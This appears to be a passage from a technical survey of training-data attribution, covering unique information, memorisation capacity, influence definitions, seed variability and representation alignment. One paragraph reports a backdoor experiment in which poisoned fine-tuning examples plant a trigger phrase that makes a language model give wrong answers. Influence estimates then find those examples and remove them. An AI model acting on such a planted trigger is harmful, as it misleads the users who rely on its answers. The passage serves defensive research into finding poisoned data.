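Achille and colleagues show that their definition includes Shannon mutual information as a special case. If P is the average of Q over all datasets that might have occurred, the expected information equals I(W; D), but using this P requires knowing the distribution of datasets. If P and Q are Gaussian, the result depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, which one can estimate from a single run. In a toy problem where they could calculate both, the curvature-based value was orders of magnitude larger than the Shannon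 value. They compare choosing P and Q to choosing a unit of measurement, so a statement such as "these weights contain 5.9 bits" is incomplete unless it specifies P and Q. The total also doesn't show which examples the bits came from.

### What one example adds

The unique information of example Xᵢ is how much the trained weights W reveal about it to someone who already knows the rest of the dataset, D₋ᵢ. Formally, it is the conditional mutual information I(W; Xᵢ | D₋ᵢ). *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) makes it computable through a series of approximations.

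Training on the full dataset with many seeds gives a distribution of weights, p(W | D). The exact definition compares this with the average distribution that would result if random other examples took the place of Xᵢ. That would mean retraining for every replacement, so they compare p(W | D) with p(W | D₋ᵢ), the distribution after training without the example:

sample information = KL( p(W | D) ‖ p(W | D₋ᵢ) ).

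The approximation, averaged over the examples that could have been in that position, is never smaller than the unique information and can be much larger. For a linear regression on 80 points in the plane, the calculated unique information of one example was about 1.3, and the approximation was about 3.0.

With a fixed seed each distribution shrinks to a single point, and the relative entropy between two different points is infinite. So Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights after training. If w and w₋ᵢ are the weights with and without the example, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the smoothed value is

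½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ),

which is half the squared distance between the two results, measured in units of the noise.

The same construction works for a model's outputs or activations, and therefore for a probe function. Suppose removing one page lowers the score of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0.62 to 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The smoothed information is ½ × (0.02 / 0.01)² = 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. A rise to 0.64 would also give 2 nats, because the difference is squared. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would reduce the information to 0.5 nats.

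The formula squares and rescales the leave-one-out effect. It measures a causal effect, even though its name suggests a statistical dependence, because the second training run is an intervention that removes the example.

To avoid that second run for every example, Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights, for which an exact formula gives the effect of removing an example. They checked this method against real retraining on image tasks with 1,000 examples each. Without regularisation, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in predictions was 0.993 for a wide network with one hidden layer, and 0.877 and 0.895 for two larger pretrained networks. The correlation was only 0.033 for a small convolutional network trained from scratch, but 0.875 when the same network was pretrained. The approximation relies on the weights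 staying close to their initial values, so it may be unreliable for studying how features first form from random weights.

Their measurements on individual examples fit the idea of uniqueness. When they gave 10% of the examples random labels, the mislabelled ones had much more information on average than the rest. In a dataset of 4,000 deer and 4,200 "pets", made up of 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher than the dogs. The scores also depend on the training run. Two sets of scores from different random initialisations of the final layer had a correlation of only about 0.36.

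They then removed the examples with the least unique information and retrained. Accuracy barely changed at first, but removing more than 80% of the examples did more harm than removing the same number of the most informative ones, because the remaining examples included many outliers. Recalculating the scores after each 5% of removals gave much better results. A typical example can be removed with little effect while similar ones remain, but it matters more as they are removed. The several hundred copies of the encyclopedia article about the bridge would each have almost no unique information, even if the article was the main source of the feature.

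### How much a language model can memorise

Unique information compares one example with the others in the dataset, while research on memorisation compares it with what a model could have predicted anyway. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the answer. A model that outputs the right digits may have stored the text, or it may be able to multiply.

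They therefore measure how much the trained model shortens the description of a text when a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, is already available. Encoding a text with a model's help takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. The memorised information is the number of bits needed with the reference model, minus the number needed with whichever of the two models assigns the text a higher probability. If the reference model gives a page probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁵, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. If the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁵, it has memorised zero bits. Unlike I(W; D), this measure is defined for a single model and a single text.

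Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general knowledge to learn. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits and each sequence 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. As the datasets grew, the total memorised information rose and then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no training data.

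These are the amounts that models stored in practice, and a better training procedure might let them store more. The amount also depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of transformers.

On real text, models memorised less of each sample as the training set grew, and they began to perform better on new text once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at that size, the model's total capacity would be about one bit for every 500 training tokens.

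So an average page should leave very little trace, and their tests of membership inference support this. These tests use a model's loss on a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy score (F1, where 0.5 means guessing) was about 0.96 after training on 19 million examples and 0.55 after training on 171 million. However, some texts leave much more trace than others. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models are much more likely to emit a training text the more often it occurs in the data.

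The definition depends only on the finished model and the text, not on how training went. Its designers meant this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for tracing causes, because a model can score highly on a page that was never in its corpus if the corpus contained a near-copy. This happens with real text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes work by Shilov and colleagues on "mosaic memory", in which models assemble a memorised passage from several partly overlapping versions of it. The 15 bits in the example above therefore show that the weights contain information about the page, but not that the information came from training on that page.

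### What a coin flip adds

The same difference between information about an example and the effect of that example caused a long dispute in privacy research. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data point changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) imagine that Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Their answers are related, so the published result can reveal something about Ada through Byron's answer as well as her own. Some researchers concluded that the guarantee implicitly assumes participants are unrelated.

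Tschantz and colleagues answer that the guarantee limits the effect of a data point and needs no such assumption. The assumption would be needed only to limit what the output reveals about Ada. They also distinguish Ada's answer from her health. Changing only her answer would change one entry, but changing her genes would probably have changed Byron's entry too, and the effect could be twice as large. Similarly, editing one web page about the bridge changes one document, whereas painting the bridge grey would have changed thousands.

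Inclusion by coin flip makes the two questions coincide. For each page i, toss a fair coin, and let Bᵢ be 1 if the page goes into the corpus and 0 if it stays out. Train, and record the weights. As with the coin for the travel collection, nothing else affects the toss, so if Bᵢ and W are dependent across repetitions, including the page must have changed the weights. In the notation for interventions,

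P(W | do(Bᵢ = 1)) = P(W | Bᵢ = 1),

and I(Bᵢ; W) measures a causal influence. The formula for mutual information is as symmetric as before, and the direction comes entirely from the coin. The same holds for any property computed from the weights, such as whether the bridge feature formed.

Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each training run includes a certain page, and the feature forms in 60% of runs with the page and 40% of runs without it. The mutual information between the coin flip and the feature is then about 0.029 bits. It would be the same if the percentages were reversed, so the difference of 20 percentage points is more useful to report because it shows whether the page promotes or suppresses the feature. With fifty runs of each kind, that difference would be about twice its standard error, just enough to distinguish it from chance.

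Steinke and Zakynthinou use coin tosses to avoid the infinite values described at the start of this section. They imagine n pairs of candidate examples and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair enters training. An observer who knows all the pairs then tries to infer the coin tosses from the weights. Each toss contains one bit, so the weights can reveal at most n bits, and an algorithm that reveals k of its examples and nothing else reveals k bits. The unused candidates are hypothetical in their work. If a laboratory actually chose its training examples this way, successful membership inference would be causal evidence, because guessing from the weights which member of a pair was used, and being right more than half the time, would show that the choice affected training.

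### Copies and combinations

A positive dependence on the coin shows an effect, but there can still be an effect when the dependence or the unique information is zero. Two small cases show why.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two examples that each consist of a single bit, and let W be a single weight. In the first case, X₂ is always a copy of X₁, the shared bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and training sets W to that bit. Together the examples have one bit of information about W. But either example alone is enough to determine W, so the other adds nothing, and each has zero unique information about W.

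In the second case, the bits are independent and W is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. As with the two file formats in the last section, neither bit affects W on average, but each determines W once the other is fixed.

| | Identical bits, W copies one | Independent bits, W is their exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| I(W; X₁) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| I(W; X₂) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
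| I(W; X₁ given X₂) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| I(W; X₂ given X₁) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| I(W; both) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Researchers call the first pattern redundancy and the second synergy. The separate values don't add up to the total in either column. Measuring information one example at a time counts the copies twice and misses the combination, while measuring unique information misses the copies and counts the combination twice. Morris and colleagues prove that when examples are independent, the sum of the separate amounts of memorised information is a lower bound on the total. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave a full account of synergy between examples as an open problem.

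The copies also pose the same problem as the travel guides and encyclopedia articles that always occur together, and no better measure could remove it. Training may have copied X₁ or X₂ into the weight, or it may have set the weight to 1 if at least one of the bits is 1, or only if both are. These four rules disagree only when the bits differ, which never happens in the records, so all four fit. This violates overlap, the condition that every data choice being compared has some chance of occurring. Setting the two bits independently would restore overlap. Each rule would then predict a different pair of results for datasets with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 and datasets with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1.

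Even when we know the rule completely, the individual copies may get no credit. For example, if a weight follows the majority of three identical bits, changing any one bit leaves the weight unchanged, but changing all three reverses it. The measure of causal strength from the last section, which cuts an arrow and feeds in random values, gives 0 bits for each arrow and 1 bit for the three together. Janzing and colleagues explicitly allow a set of arrows to have positive strength when each arrow in it has none.

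Tossing an independent coin for each example guarantees overlap, but the runs in which a given example changes the outcome may be very rare. Suppose the bridge feature forms whenever the corpus contains at least one of 20 copies of an article. With a fair coin for each copy, a given copy matters only if the other 19 are all left out, which happens on average once in 524,288 runs. Tossing one coin for the whole group would reveal the group's effect almost immediately, but not the effect of any single copy. Including each copy with a probability of 5% would leave out the other 19 in about 38% of runs, making a single copy's effect easy to detect. However, this would measure the effect in corpora with about one copy of the article, while the actual corpus has 20.

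## What must be fixed before influence has a definite value?

The effect of removing one copy of the encyclopedia article about the bridge depends on how many other copies the corpus contains. So the article's influence has no definite value until we specify the corpus and several other things.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define an influence by three choices:

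- a behaviour B, which is a number computed from the model, such as its loss on a test question or the score of the bridge feature
- an intervention on the training example, such as deleting it or giving it extra weight
- a counterfactual training process, which turns the altered data into an altered model, for instance by retraining from scratch or by making one further update to the finished weights.

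If W is the actual model and Wₖ is the model that results from intervening on example k, then

influence of k = E[ B(Wₖ) − B(W) ],

where E averages over whatever is random. (The process must also settle whether the rest of the data stay the same, which they may not if the model helps to produce them.)

This formula compares Wₖ with the existing model, so it also counts any change that the process would have caused without the intervention. Suppose a little more training raises the bridge score from 0.62 to 0.65 on the full corpus, and to 0.64 with one page deleted. The formula gives the deletion an influence of +0.02, but the score is 0.01 lower than in a control run with the same extra training on the full corpus. Comparing with the control subtracts the same 0.03 from every example's influence, so it can reverse the sign but doesn't change how the examples rank.

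Two methods can therefore disagree because they estimate different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or because they estimate the same quantity with different accuracy. Only the second kind of disagreement shows that at least one method is inaccurate, and it doesn't show which one.

### Changing one choice at a time

To separate the two reasons, Li and colleagues used a model simple enough for accurate calculation, a regularised logistic regression trained on 20,000 small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. Its training loss has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 query images, then changed one choice and ranked them again.

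They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, with a small convolutional network.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | τ, logistic regression | τ, small network |
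|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and query logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | One update and five updates | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Process | One update and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

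The query logit is the raw score that the model gives the correct class before turning scores into probabilities. An update that raises every class's logit by 1 raises the query logit but leaves the probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged. The hard margin is the query logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The soft margin rises exactly when the loss falls, so the two rank training examples identically for a given query.

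The largest disagreement in the logistic regression comes from changing the training process. A single update on an example moves the weights in proportion to that example's gradient. The inverse-Hessian response, which influence functions use, estimates how far the optimum would move if the example had slightly more weight and the model were retrained to completion. That movement is largest in directions where the loss is flat.

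Suppose the loss has curvature 10 along one direction of weight space and 0.1 along another, and a query is equally sensitive to both. Training example A pushes the weights with strength 1 along the steep direction, and example B pushes them with strength 0.5 along the flat one. After one update, A has twice B's effect. After full re-optimisation, each push is divided by the curvature along its direction, so A's effect is 1/10 = 0.1 and B's is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

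A τ of 0.043 means the two rankings order about 52% of pairs the same way. They still share 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with about 5% by chance, so the most influential examples overlap more than the overall correlation suggests.

The near-zero values for deletion in the small network are harder to interpret. The signs of the two influences agreed for only 5% and 11% of the candidates, whereas unrelated signs would agree about half the time. Re-optimising the network may have shifted the loss in the same direction whatever the intervention, as in the example of the missing control run. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the calculation rather than a real difference between deleting an example and giving it extra weight.

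Li and colleagues also held all three choices fixed and compared linear estimates with exact results. When the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, agreement fell as the update grew. Agreement stayed high for the query logit, which is a linear function of the weights in logistic regression.

The choice of behaviour matters in language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 with wrong answers and another 500 with explanations taken from other questions. They measured how well several influence estimators ranked each corrupted group above the rest, on a scale where random ranking scores about 0.10 and perfect ranking scores 1. For wrong answers, the estimators scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when the behaviour was based on the answer token, but only between 0.11 and 0.13 when it was loss on the explanation. The order reversed for wrong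 explanations, where one estimator scored 0.596 with loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin.

In another experiment, 500 of the 5,000 training examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time. After the researchers deleted the 500 examples with the highest estimated influence on the answer logit and retrained the model, it succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they deleted the poisoned examples instead. Here, removing the group of examples selected by estimated influence had the predicted effect.

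### Similarity as an influence

A simple way to look for the source of a behaviour is to find training texts whose activations resemble those of the query. Li and colleagues show that this similarity is an exact influence, although of an artificial kind. Let h(x) be the activation vector for text x, and let a linear readout w·h(x) produce a score. Now take one gradient step of size η that raises the readout's score on training example x, holding the activations fixed. The weights change from w to w + ηh(x), so the score on a query q changes by exactly

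η h(q)·h(x).

If h(q) = (1, 0), h(x) = (0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, the change is 0.08. This is the usual similarity score multiplied by the constant η.

Retraining without x would change the activations as well as the readout, and the result would depend on everything else in the corpus. If the corpus contains twenty copies of an article, each copy has the same high similarity to a query about the bridge, even if deleting one has no effect. A text that was never in the corpus can also have a high similarity to the query.

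The artificial update also ignores the example's label, since it raises the score whatever the correct answer is. Li and colleagues tested the consequences on CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had wrong labels. Ranking images by similarity to trusted images was barely better than random ranking at finding the wrong labels, scoring 0.216 against 0.198. Several estimators that used the labels scored much higher, up to 0.602.

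### One run or many

The average in the definition of influence matters little for logistic regression, but a neural network can give quite different results with different seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore distinguish the effect of data on one particular model from the average effect on newly trained models. To study one model, they fix its initial weights and the order of its data. Deleting an example means setting its weight in the loss to zero, so that the other examples stay in their original batches. (Reshuffling the remaining examples with the same random number would give them a different order, so even "the same seed" needs a definition.)

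When the seed is random, the expected squared error of any prediction has two parts: the squared difference between the prediction and the average result over seeds, and the variance between seeds, which no knowledge of the data can reduce. For example, if a feature forms in 60% of runs on a given corpus, the best prediction is 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. When the seed is fixed, the variance is zero.

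Fixing the seed can also show how often a page creates a feature and how often it prevents one, which separate sets of runs cannot. In the earlier example, a feature forms in 60% of runs with a page and 40% without it. The page might create the feature under 20% of seeds and make no difference under the rest, or it might create the feature under 60% of seeds and prevent it under the other 40%. Both possibilities produce the same percentages, so no number of unpaired runs could distinguish them, but running each seed once with the page and once without it would.

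*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines the expected leave-one-out effect as the average of these run-specific effects over all initial weights and batch selections, and notes that the average can hide variation between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can measure this difference by the change in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

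Suppose the bridge feature scores 0.5 in every run that includes a certain page. Without the page, it scores 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. Removing the page leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 0.16. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions (in the root-mean-square version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use) is 0.4. Similarly, in their regression example with one input variable, removing data point 31 shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, whereas removing data point 30 shifted the mean most.

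Averaging over seeds also limits the agreement between loss and soft margin in the table. Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours give the same ranking if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, but their proof covers only the case of one counterfactual model per example. Suppose the feature scores 0.5 in every run without page 1, and 0 or 0.9 with equal probability without page 2. The average score is lower without page 2 (0.45 against 0.5). Squaring the scores before averaging makes the average lower without page 1 (0.25 against 0.405). So researchers have to choose the measurement scale before averaging.

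For a single page in a large corpus, the difference between the distributions is usually tiny. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, and deleting the page lowers the average by 0.01. It would take about 800 runs with the page and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If each run with the page is paired with a run without it that uses the same seed, and the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that an estimator may agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining because of noise in the retraining rather than a fault in the estimator.

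In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show how much the effects of training data can differ between runs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic, and estimated how much each block of 512 tokens affected the loss on unseen arithmetic problems. Over short stretches of training, the estimates predicted well the results of deleting blocks and retraining within the same run. But when they scored the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation with the original scores was only between −0.01 and 0.09.

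Patterns across kinds of data did recur. In the larger model, worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, and they were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%.

The weak correlation between runs doesn't rule out a stable average effect for each block. If the correlation between two runs is 0.05, a standard formula predicts that averages over 20 runs would have a correlation of about 0.5 with averages over another 20. But a ranking of blocks from one run would be a poor guide to their average effects.

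### Is it the same representation in another run?

Averaging over seeds assumes that the probe function measures the same thing in every run, which is true of the loss on a fixed text but may not be true of the activation along a fixed direction.

A model whose last layer has two dimensions scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the current activation vector and that token's vector. Rotating all these vectors by 90 degrees turns each (a, b) into (−b, a).

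| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on text about the bridge | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Activation on text about tax law | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Vector for the token "Francisco" | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Vector for the token "deduction" | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) |
| Score of "Francisco" on bridge text, tax text | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Score of "deduction" on bridge text, tax text | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

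The rotation changes every direction and leaves every output the same. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives 1 on bridge text in the original model and 0 in the rotated one. If the rotated model had been trained without the bridge pages, a researcher might wrongly conclude that deleting the pages had removed the feature.

In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such a rotation would generally change the network's output. But swapping two neurons along with their connections would not, so "neuron 512" may still represent different things in two training runs.

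Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove how much the outputs do determine. Their theorem covers models that score outputs by an inner product, as above, including the GPT family of language models. If f(x) is the activation vector just before the output and g(y) is the vector for token y, the log ratio of the probabilities of tokens y and y′ is

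(g(y) − g(y′))·f(x).

Two models with identical probabilities must agree on this number for every pair of tokens. With M dimensions, M suitable pairs give M linear equations, which can be solved for one model's activations in terms of the other's. The activations are therefore equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem requires enough variety among the tokens for the equations to be independent.

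Besides rotating activations, a linear map can change the angle between them. In the example above, one could leave the bridge activation at (1, 0), move the tax activation to (1, 1), and change the token vectors to compensate. Every score would stay the same, but the two activations would no longer be at right angles. So the outputs don't determine the angle between two features, or which directions should count as features at all.

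The result concerns the last layer before the output. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly similar than the three earlier layers they tested. The proof also assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separate training runs won't produce. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies models whose outputs are only close. Outputs can be close on average but still differ greatly on a few texts. If one model lacks a feature that lowers loss by 5 bits on one text in a million, its average loss is higher by only 0.000005 bits per text.

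Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to pick out particular directions, add randomness of their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of one language model, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. Each had 32,768 features. They paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

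Only 42% of features were shared. The share was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with about 131,000 features. Many unshared features still had clear interpretations, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

Because the language model was the same throughout, this mismatch provides a baseline for comparing retrained models. If 60% of features have no counterpart after somebody retrains the model without the bridge pages, but 58% have none when only the autoencoder's seed changes, the missing features are very weak evidence that the pages mattered. The baseline varies with the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among autoencoders with an older type of sparsity penalty.

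Circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task, are ambiguous in a similar way. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised overlap with sets already found. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, always gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either.

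The 96 may matter more than you would expect from their number. Chen and colleagues found three connections that achieve 86.7% accuracy alone, and removing them from the circuits reduced accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. But when they searched separately for each of the two word orders in the test sentences, they found accurate circuits that didn't include the three.

The search criterion also affects the overlap. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the name right, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. A stricter definition of the behaviour therefore narrows the range of possible circuits but doesn't leave just one. If the question is which data produced "the circuit" for a task, the probe function has to include the search method, because two searches of the same trained model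 can find different circuits.

### Making runs comparable

One remedy is a functional probe, which measures what a representation does on fixed inputs without relying on its coordinates. The induction score does this for a single attention head, and taking the highest score among all heads makes the measure independent of the head's position. For the bridge feature, one could fit a new linear classifier in each model to separate bridge text from other text, then measure its accuracy on new examples. An invertible linear map of the activations would not change the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach.

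A classifier used as a functional probe shows only that information is available in a model's representations. The model may not use that information, and two models may use it in different ways. If the research question concerns one direction or one circuit, using such a probe replaces that question with a broader one.

Alignment means keeping the particular direction and looking for its counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose do this for lists of features by pairing them across runs. Roeder and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that make two sets of activations as highly correlated as possible. They warn that noisy dimensions can create false correlations, so they first reduce each set to its main components.

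A flexible map can also hide the effect under study. A map fitted on bridge text may compensate for a real change in how the model represents the bridge, but without that text, the data may not determine the map along the bridge direction, because other text varies little in that direction. Aligning several pairs of runs trained on the same corpus at least shows how much mismatch to expect when the data haven't changed.

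Training copies of a shared checkpoint on different data, as in the forked-run experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, avoids some of these problems. At first, a direction found at the checkpoint is the same in every copy and doesn't need to be aligned. It becomes less comparable across copies as they diverge, especially if they branch early in training.

Lee and colleagues used branches to test their estimates, but they measured loss rather than an internal feature. In their model with 152 million parameters, they started four 100-step training windows at different points as the model learned a new kind of arithmetic problem. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was at least 0.86 in every window. In a smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed.

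They also continued training the larger model from a checkpoint at which it solved 17 of 200 test problems. It solved none after training without the worked examples, compared with 148 after training with the same number of randomly chosen blocks removed. This is strong evidence that the worked examples mattered from that point on, though perhaps partly because they had the same format as the test.

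Branching from a checkpoint changes which counterfactual is measured. Every copy inherits what the model learned before the checkpoint, so the comparison assigns no influence to earlier pages, even if they contributed most to forming the feature. Branching earlier would include more of the feature's history but give the copies more time to diverge.

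## What do experiments that change the training data show?

Researchers have three main ways to vary training data. They can edit the corpus and retrain, randomly choose which examples to include and estimate their effects by regression, or use existing variation, such as the order in which a model was trained on its data. They use these designs to separate the effects of the data from common causes that a comparison of training data and representations alone can't rule out.

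### How often a fact occurs

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, made such a comparison for about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns its internal vector s for Miles Davis into a vector o that yields the word "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. But for some relations, a single linear formula,

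o ≈ Ws + b,

approximates the whole computation for nearly every subject. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the vector for one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as "guitar", and recorded how often this worked. They call the success rate "causality", but it measures the effect of an activation on an output, not the effect of the training data.

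The exact training batches for two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, are public, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and object had appeared together by each of eight points in training. A relation's average count correlated with its success rate at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the object's. The success rate averaged above 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for the larger OLMo model, 4,000 times for the smaller one, and 2,000 times for GPT-J, a third model.

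All of these findings are correlational. Merullo and colleagues say in their appendix that they cannot draw causal conclusions about exposure because retraining on altered data was too expensive. The checkpoints do weaken the alternative explanation that linear representations simply take a long time to form, since frequent relations often had them at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens.

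Frequent relations may also appear in a wider range of texts than rare ones. Countries and their largest cities appear together in news, travel writing and statistics, while stars and their constellations probably do so in fewer kinds of text. Variety of wording could matter as much as the number of times a pair appears together. Merullo and colleagues speculate that how a fact is presented has little effect, but they didn't test this.

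They also tried the prediction in reverse, using a regression fitted on OLMo to estimate from GPT-J's representations how often the answers to factual questions occurred in its training data. The estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the probabilities of the model's answers. This method could help researchers investigate models whose training data are secret. But it relies on the same symmetric dependence between frequency and linearity, so it would work just as well if the two had a common cause.

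### Removing the suspected cause

Researchers can test whether suspected data shaped a representation by removing or changing that data, training again with everything else the same, and measuring the representation in both models. This design assumes that the edit changes nothing else that matters. The difference between the two models must also be larger than the usual difference between models trained with different random seeds.

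Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied a version of it to a well-known structure. Language models tend to represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a regularity in text: how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove the connection for word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. The dot product of the vectors for words i and j approximates

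Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ],

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs. This is the logarithm in the formula for mutual information, taken for a single pair of words.

An example with four seasons shows why a circle appears. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie on a circle in seasonal order.

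So the obvious suspect is the co-occurrence of months with each other. Karkada and colleagues calculated M for the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia, then set Pᵢⱼ equal to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes those entries zero. They computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the entries that the edit had removed. (The researchers left out May when locating the circle, because "may" is also a verb.)

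This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Suppose that each of the four seasons has nine such words, which co-occur with everything exactly as the season's name does. If we set all co-occurrence entries among the four names to zero, including each name with itself, and compute the best two-dimensional embeddings, the names keep their order and their distance from the centre falls only from 1 to about 0.91. Karkada and colleagues prove that the effect of such an edit vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows.

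They also tested the explanation on smaller tables. With the month entries still at zero, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

| | Months' co-occurrences kept | Months' co-occurrences set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal words included | Circle | Circle |
| Only non-seasonal words included | Circle, according to the theory | No clear order |

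The bottom row suggests that the months' co-occurrences would produce the circle if the seasonal words were absent. The top row alone could make those co-occurrences seem irrelevant, because deleting one sufficient source has no visible effect while another remains, as with copies of one article. The null result still shows that the rest of the data can produce the representation without the deleted part.

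Deleting all the substitutes would be difficult here. Even randomly chosen words helped to reconstruct the circle, though less than the most seasonal ones, so information about the time of year seems to be spread thinly across the vocabulary. Removing all of it would leave a corpus quite unlike ordinary language. The cause in this case is a statistical pattern across the whole corpus, which no short list of documents could represent.

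Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in the language model Gemma 2 2B, but they didn't retrain any language model on edited data, so the evidence that the circle survives the edit comes from word embeddings. They cite a related result by Chiang and colleagues, who removed from a corpus every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Analogies between word vectors trained on the remaining text still worked.

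### One edit, several changes

Deleting text is much less precise than setting entries in a table to zero, which leaves every other entry unchanged. Removing every sentence that mentions two months would also remove the other words in those sentences, make the months rarer and shorten the corpus. If the circle then disappeared, any of these changes could be the cause.

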